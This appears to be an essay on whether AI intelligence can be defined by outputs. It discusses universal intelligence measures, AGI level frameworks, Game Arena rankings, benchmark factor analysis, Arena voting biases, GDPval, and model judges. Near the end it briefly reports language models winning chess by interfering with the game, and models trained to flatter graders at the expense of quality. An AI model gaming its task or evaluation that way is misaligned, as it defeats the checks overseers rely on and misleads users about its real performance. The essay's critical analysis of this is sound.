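There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve notes, any sensible player will have noticed the pattern, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who missed the pattern might say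 no and survive. This game needs a longer program than one in which saying yes always wins the note, so it has less weight, and on average the sensible player scores higher.

A toy case with three environments shows how a specialist can lose to a modest generalist. The specialist plays perfect chess and presses buttons at random. The generalist learns simple patterns but always loses at chess. The program lengths are invented:

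| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A light shows which button pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0002, or about 0.078. The generalist scores 0.1125 + 0.025, or about 0.138. Perfect chess adds less to the score than an extra 0.002 of reward in the first button game would. In reality, chess would have far less weight than it does here. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, the weight would be about 10<sup>−301</sup>.

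Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, ranking it below a very simple program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

They also apply the measure to Block's lookup machine and say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Widening the domain to infinitely many environments does not exclude such tables. A finite number of environments carry almost all the total weight, and nearly all the reward in each arrives within a finite time. A large enough table of prepared actions could therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

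### The choice of language

Like Chollet's formula, Υ depends on the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. A fixed list of intelligence tests would have the same weakness, since developers could prepare a system for everything on it.

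*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that estimates the measure using environments generated from random programs in a very small programming language. The results stayed much the same after minor changes to the language.

Larger changes are a serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language. Any program will run in a new language if a translator is placed in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length. Legg and Hutter take some comfort from this limit, but a translator of only 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

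Someone who wanted Stockfish to win could design a language in which the single digit 0 runs a game of chess and every other program has to begin with twenty 1s. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and all other environments together would have at most a millionth. In the toy case, the specialist's score would rise to about 0.5 and the generalist's would fall to about 0.0000001. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his proof that for any environment, there is a language in which that environment almost completely determines every agent's score.

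Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same language as the measure. Under a different language, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any strategy a computer can follow can score close to the maximum.

The natural defence is to allow only simple languages that nobody has designed to favour a particular agent. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between such languages would barely change the ranking of highly intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one.

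Even with a reasonable language, most of the weight goes to trivial environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, but the few that don't almost completely determine an agent's score. Two agents could therefore have nearly equal scores even if only one could play chess, write a novel or run a hospital.

### Efficiency across domains

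Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization", which builds on his measure of optimization power, is a less formal way to widen the domain. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. People can look at both and learn to build either. "Efficient" means that a system gets less credit if it uses more time, computation or other resources to get the same result.

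Legg and Hutter think that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, and they don't think its much smaller brain would make it more intelligent than the person. The example counts against dividing results by resources, but not against comparing systems under the same limit, such as a chess clock, because the rat and the person would tie.

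Yudkowsky's phrase also doesn't specify which domains count or how much weight each gets. If one system is better at chess and another at medicine, the definition can't be used to rank them until someone chooses the weights.

### Superhuman but narrow

Researchers at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They proposed a way to classify progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. The first of their six principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. They accept that a system could qualify without thinking or understanding as people do, but add that research into how AI systems work internally may eventually let us measure processes too.

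Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version, and a general system must reach the grade on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They list Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 in the lowest general grade, "emerging", although it was already competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

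This is a good answer to the complaint about narrowness, because it gives Stockfish full credit for its chess without suggesting that it can do anything else. But not every entry follows from capabilities alone. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, "No AI". A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so by their own standard it should be superhuman but narrow, like Stockfish. They don't explain the difference, which is hard to justify except by a view about which kinds of process count as AI. Deep Blue's place is also uncertain, since they call it a virtuoso, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, calls its chess superhuman.

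*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, kept the levels and the six principles. A group including several of the same researchers published a larger revision in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) replace the narrow and general columns with a profile of ten abilities, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. For each ability, the profile records the percentage of people the system outperforms on private tests. It still describes what a system can do, not how. One exception is "thought generation", which the researchers include among the abilities though they say it may be impossible to evaluate.

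The comparison group changed as well. The 2023 framework compares a chess program with adults who can play chess. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, many of whom barely know the rules. A program that plays like an average club member would be rated competent by the first standard but would probably beat nearly everyone in the second group.

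Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. A chatbot that can use Stockfish would then be superhuman at chess, even if the language model inside it played badly. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator, and they suggest giving human participants the same tools. But if both sides used Stockfish, we would learn very little about either the chatbot or the people from a chess test.

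### Chess, poker and Werewolf

If skill in one domain reliably predicted skill in others, the choice of domains would matter much less. Kaggle's Game Arena can test this because many of the same language models play three very different games there. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind and Kaggle added two games alongside chess because people rarely have complete information when they make real decisions.

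In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. In poker, each pair plays 20,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers deal every sequence of 100 hands twice and swap the players' cards the second time. A model's score is its average winnings per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet.

Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to eliminate, and each day the surviving players debate and vote on whom to expel. One villager can protect another player at night, and a second can check a player's identity. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed about 31,500 games. Because a model's chance of winning depends heavily on its role and its teammates, they estimated how much each model contributed in each role instead of just counting wins.

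Eight models have published ratings in all three games. Their rankings within that group are:

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other. For these eight models, the correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, so even 0.62 is weak evidence.

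Skill carried over very well from one form of chess to another, but not to poker. Unreliable chess results are unlikely to explain the difference. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeated the chess tournament from 20 popular openings, all eleven competitors finished in the same order, except that the top two swapped places.

A chess rating would not have revealed how these models bet at poker or how much they won or lost. Gemini 3 Pro lost 15 units per 100 hands because it played too cautiously, betting in only 55% of hands. GPT-5.2 bet in 96% of hands and won 47 units per 100. Betting often wasn't enough to win, though, since GPT-5 mini bet in 90% of hands and lost 95 units per 100.

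### One ability or several

Larger studies of AI benchmarks seem to support the opposite conclusion. They use factor analysis and related methods, which psychologists developed to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers use these methods to look for a single scale, or factor, that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In people, one factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

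For language models, the share of variation explained by a single factor is often higher. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Older results vary more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study that found a general factor explaining about 66%, and another, of 29 models, that found three separate but related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

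These studies can be right about benchmarks without contradicting the results from Game Arena. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Within a single class the link almost disappears. Krakauer's sample mixes old and new models, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. Game Arena compared leading models that were all available in early 2026, so age explains much less of the difference between them. Krakauer also warns that developers train their models on overlapping data and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

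Krakauer's results for separate periods loosely fit this explanation. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length had begun to specialise, but the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm this.

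A more direct test is to hide one benchmark and predict its scores from the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which includes this kind of test, finds that studying the structure of the scores and testing their predictive power lead to different conclusions about benchmarks of economic value. A strong common factor therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions about a new domain.

Even a very strong common factor would not show that the models share one underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical summary of scores from a cause that produces them. Overlapping skills could also explain the common factor, since a model that reads questions more accurately will do better on any written test.

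None of these studies includes a specialised chess engine. Stockfish would score nothing on tests of law or programming, and adding a few hundred engines to the sample would greatly weaken the correlations. How well chess predicts other abilities depends on which players are compared. It may be a useful sign among people, but it is a doubtful one among language models. The old gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, for example, still does well on chessbenchllm's list but would be a poor choice for most other work.

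### Who chooses the domains

Game Arena has no combined rating yet, although Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan one. Which model comes first will depend on how important they judge each game to be. With the same results, GPT-5.2 has the best average rank of the eight models if the three games count equally, but Gemini 3 Pro overtakes it if chess counts double.

Researchers also choose the rules of each game. In early trials, the villagers won 73% of Werewolf games, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjusted the rules until the figure fell to 57%. They tested each version by having Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles, and the same model later came first. There is no evidence that this testing helped the model, but testing with a different one might have led them to different rules.

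*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same issue about *Levels of AGI*. It objects that the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, with no fixed procedure for making them. The worry is reasonable because Google DeepMind builds some of the systems that such a framework would grade. Burnell and colleagues partly address it by asking for independent checks of both the tests and the results.

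Other critics doubt that there is a correct choice. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no precise meaning, because people differ greatly and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more modest criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the *Levels of AGI* framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Grades are an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Chess could be one task, or hundreds if each type of endgame counts separately.

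Reporting a profile avoids the need for a total, and it is enough to compare two systems whenever one is at least as good as the other at everything. But someone still has to decide what the profile includes, and it can hide weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which grades systems in its own set of ten areas, warns that AI systems often use their strengths to compensate for severe weaknesses, which makes their abilities look broader than they are.

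The claim that Stockfish is more intelligent at chess than Kasparov requires only the choices that the organizers of a chess tournament already make, not a weighting of different domains. Stockfish would beat Kasparov under almost any of those choices. Without the words "at chess", whether the claim is true depends on how much everything else counts, and Kasparov can also write books, drive a car and learn a new game from a page of rules.

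## Domains where quality has to be judged

The rules of chess fix which moves are legal and what counts as a win, so a tournament doesn't need a panel of judges. If a thousand games are too few to compare two engines, they can play another thousand. Most paid work is harder to score. No rule settles whether an essay is good, so someone has to judge it, and a client who settles a lawsuit will never know how the trial would have gone.

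To apply the output view to such work, someone has to supply a standard of success. Counting correct diagnoses, for example, isn't enough. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A doctor who tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time. A second doctor finds nine of the ten cancers but also tells 50 healthy people they have cancer, so she is right 94.9% of the time. She is the better doctor if missing a cancer is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. A biopsy can show which patients had cancer, but someone still has to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other.

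Legal advice is also hard to judge by results because they depend partly on luck. A client can lose a strong case because a witness forgets something, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Luck affects poker too, but testers can reduce its effect by having models play thousands of hands, whereas nobody can try the same lawsuit thousands of times. Even in poker, the testers had to define success. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model without that instruction might reasonably protect its money or play to entertain.

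The standard for an essay depends on what the essay is for, since a good obituary would make a poor exam answer. Loukides (2022) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that any useful definition of intelligence must start with what people want the system to do. A shop's recommendation system succeeds if a customer wants one of the ten products it suggests, but a self-driving car has to meet a far higher standard.

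### Judges who reject too much or accept too much

The standard usually comes from a human judge. Block complained that judges in the Turing test could reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one that fooled them.

His example of a mindless success is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. The program ranks its key words. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it replies with a question about the father, because "father" ranks above "everybody". It can also swap "you" and "I" to turn a remark back into a question. When it finds no key word, it returns to an earlier remark that contained "my", and if that fails too, it uses a stock reply. The program takes about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

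Later experiments support both complaints. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program and then said which it was. Participants took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time, GPT-4 54% of the time, and real humans only 67% of the time. In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4 with different instructions.

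The instructions a model receives can decide whether it passes a Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a program at the same time. When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human significantly more than half the time. Without the persona, the same model did not reliably pass, though it had the same knowledge and differed only in manner.

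These failures damage the Turing test more than they damage the output view, because the experimenters asked who was human, not who gave better answers. A tester can ask about quality instead, but has to choose the question carefully.

### A circular definition

Block considers asking the judge whether each respondent is as intelligent as an average person. He objects that this makes the definition circular. If "intelligent" means "what judges call intelligent", the judges have to understand the word before they can apply the test that is supposed to define it. The definition also means that judges can't be mistaken, even if they call ELIZA intelligent. And the original problem remains, since a judge who dislikes a mechanical style can still hold it against a machine.

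Judges can compare two essays without circularity if their standard for essays doesn't mention intelligence. They could check whether the facts are correct, whether the conclusion follows and whether a newcomer could understand the essay. But people also praise essays for being insightful. If a judge can explain insight only as what an intelligent writer shows, the definition of intelligence is circular again. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules define checkmate purely by where the pieces stand.

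In some domains, the audience's reaction is the standard. A comedian who makes nobody laugh has failed, whatever experts think of the jokes. In Werewolf, the deception game in Kaggle's Game Arena, a werewolf that fools a gullible villager has played well. A defender of the output view can define success in these domains as pleasing or persuading a certain audience without being circular. That definition would be absurd in medicine, where a diagnosis can be wrong even if the patient likes it.

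### Votes turned into ratings

The best-known ratings based on human judgement come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, much as testers rate chess players from their results. But each win records one visitor's preference, and the visitor may not know whether the winning answer was true.

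Presentation affects these votes considerably. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that the rankings changed when they controlled for length and formatting. The method adds a term for style to the rating formula, which in outline becomes:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × (A's style − B's style)

The votes determine both the models' strengths and w, the weight of style. If voters tend to prefer longer answers, w captures that preference, and the strength of a model that writes long answers falls. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that also controls for emoji and a positive tone. In that version, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped in the rankings, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

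Chess organisers don't have to decide whether to make such a correction. A longer answer might be padded, or it might include a warning that the shorter one omitted. Correcting for length improves the ranking in the first case and worsens it in the second, and nobody can tell from the votes alone which case is more common.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raised a different concern. They examined two million votes and found that a few companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because the company will tend to choose the one that had the best luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other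 models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.)

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true but doesn't answer the objection that a company can take advantage of chance differences. The reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Each copy's margin was about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes shrink the margin, and LMArena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Fresh votes after release gradually remove the advantage. Arena's 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every company to test several versions and marks their scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

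New votes can correct for luck but not for a style that voters reliably like. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental Llama 4 reached second place with long, lively answers full of emoji, and that users noticed the public version lacked them. Another million votes might have confirmed the high rating. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators defended this kind of tuning, saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They are right if the domain is pleasing Arena's visitors, but treating the rating as a measure of how well a model reasons or gives advice requires a further argument.

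### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judges. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For 220 of them, another expert in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour.

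Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in that first study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI now also uses a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting and design. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra led the models tested on it, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

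These results are impressive, but they differ from chess scores in important ways. GDPval's "wins or ties" figure counts a tie as a full win, while chess counts it as half. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good workers would each score 60%. A win rate also counts a catastrophic failure the same as a narrow loss. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

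The comparisons weren't completely blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts could identify models by their style, since OpenAI's often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who disliked machine-written work could have marked it down, as Block feared. In other cases, good presentation may have helped the models. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time when the task called for plain text and 48% when it called for PowerPoint slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The tasks also differed, so layout may explain only part of this gap. In a cleaner comparison, instructions that mostly told GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points.

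Two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a correct verdict and the experts simply made independent mistakes, that rate would mean, ignoring ties, that each was right about 82% of the time:

0.82<sup>2</sup> + 0.18<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.71

The majority verdict of nine such experts would be right about 99% of the time, so a larger panel could settle nearly every case. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* suggests that experts may also disagree because some care more about accuracy and others about appearance or ease of use. In that case, a larger panel would only measure the experts' average taste more precisely.

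Other tests of professional work are stricter. On the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This rule suits legal advice, where a single false citation can ruin an otherwise excellent document.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released a much harder test, GDPx, in November 2026. In one of its finance tasks, models have to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover, whereas GDPval supplies everything relevant with the request. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reported that the best model completed 12% of the work at launch and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken a substantial lead. The two tests use different tasks and scoring methods, so the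 low scores on GDPx are consistent with the high ones on GDPval. "Professional work" is too vague to count as a domain until someone specifies the tasks and how they are scored.

### Models as judges

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model to compare answers instead. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%).

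Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as human judges, along with some different ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text. Many changed their verdict when the testers swapped the order of the two answers. The models were even more likely to favor a wordier answer over a shorter one that meant the same thing. However, one of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, preferred shorter answers. A model's ranking could therefore depend on which judge the tester chose.

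Testers can detect an order effect by showing the model judge each pair of answers in both orders. Favouritism is much harder to establish, because a model that usually prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that these explanations are hard to separate. Separating them requires an independent measure of quality, and a tester who had one might not need the model judge.

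Using several judges helps only if they have different biases. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, warns that agreement between model judges shows that they are consistent, not that users would agree with them. Five judges that all favor long answers will agree in rating a padded one highly. A chess engine can also misjudge a player stronger than itself, but the rest of the game will often expose the mistake, while nothing comparable happens after a model misjudges an essay.

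### Checks as decisive as checkmate

Game Arena's designers chose games largely to avoid these problems. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that human and model judges are inconsistent and tend to reward long or flattering answers, which makes the results noisy. When Google launched the project, it similarly said that human voting had helped with models memorising old tests but had introduced people's subjective preferences. Games have neither problem to the same degree, because the opponent keeps changing the task and the rules decide who won. But a tester learns about a model's skill at chess or poker instead of at essays or legal advice, and the models' rankings in those two games were almost unrelated.

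Some intellectual work outside games, such as proving theorems, can have an equally decisive test. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Whether the proof passes depends only on its validity, regardless of its style, its length or its author's reputation. Block's complaints that judges can be prejudiced or charmed therefore do not apply here.

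People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because it is easy to produce a perfect proof of the wrong statement by accident. They also have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving. Under the output view, provers can therefore be ranked by how many problems from a fixed list they solve in a given time, just as chess players are ranked by results, but ranking them as mathematicians still requires judges.

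Automatic checking doesn't prevent memorisation either. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, tests whether a model's code works. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it to measure its best models because the test had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had probably seen some of the problems or solutions in training (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Working code no longer showed that the model could have solved the problem unaided. A proof of a previously unsolved problem avoids this difficulty, because there was no solution to memorise.

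### When the score becomes the target

Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This can happen even with an honest judge. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of its quality and its charm, which vary independently and by equal amounts. A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, half of the difference between its score and the mean will come from charm. Its quality will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 if the developer had chosen by quality alone.

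The answer is still much better than average, so the score hasn't become useless. The danger is greater when developers train a model on the score, because the model can then change what it produces. If praise for the user is easier to add than a correct argument, training will tend to produce more praise. Once that praise starts to replace useful content, the score can keep rising while quality falls.

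Singh and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on Arena conversations by raising their share of its training data from 0% to 70%. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions on which a model judges the answers, but the extra data did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes and so doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. The experiment is still good evidence that developers can raise a score on one kind of question much faster than they can raise general ability.

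GPT-6.2 Astra may be a recent example. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that it seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. It led several tests of professional work. But at Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own tasks, nobody loved it, and they considered it a step backwards for writing. Several users who praised it were working on mathematics and other hard technical problems. These are anecdotes, but they fit the idea that optimisation does less harm where someone can check the answer.

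Even chess scores can mislead, because language models have sometimes won by interfering with the game instead of playing it. If "winning" means that the computer records a win, those models won. To exclude such wins, the definition must count only those that a player achieves through legal moves, without tampering with the board, the opponent or the record. Human tournaments need the same rule, since a player could bribe an opponent. In Game Arena, the program that runs the game enforces the rules at every move.

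A rule that excludes tricks is much harder to write for essays than for chess. An opening that moves the reader and one that flatters the reader both appeal to the reader's feelings, but most people would call only the second a trick. They could exclude flattery by requiring that an essay persuade only through its merits, but then they would have to say what those merits are.

### Bad measurement or a bad definition

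We can test whether these faults belong to the definition or only to its measurement by imagining perfect graders, who know every relevant fact, never tire and aren't influenced by the order of the answers or by which model wrote them. Chance differences between identical models would disappear, as would favouritism, and nobody could fool these graders with a false diagnosis. These are therefore faults of measurement, and they don't refute the output view.

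Even two perfect graders could agree about every strength and weakness of two reports and still rank them differently, because one cared more about clear slides and the other about correct figures. In GDPval's results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Under the output view, neither model counts as more intelligent at writing reports until someone chooses how to weight these qualities.

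A defender can say that choosing weights is like choosing a time limit, which the definition has always required. I think this is right in principle, but in practice chess organisers announce the time limit before play starts and use it for every game, while an expert comparing two reports may never state any weights and may apply different ones to the next pair. Written marking schemes reduce this problem, but they also give developers a precise target to optimise for.

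Whether ELIZA is a counterexample to the output view depends on how the view's defender defines good conversation. If good conversation requires relevant, informed replies, ELIZA is bad at it and the people it impressed misjudged it. The output view then sensibly implies that ELIZA is not intelligent at conversation. If a conversation is good whenever it satisfies the person having it, ELIZA succeeded with Weizenbaum's secretary, and on the output view it was fairly intelligent at conversation, at least with her. A defender who finds that absurd has to define good conversation without relying on the judge's reaction, which Block doubted anyone could do.
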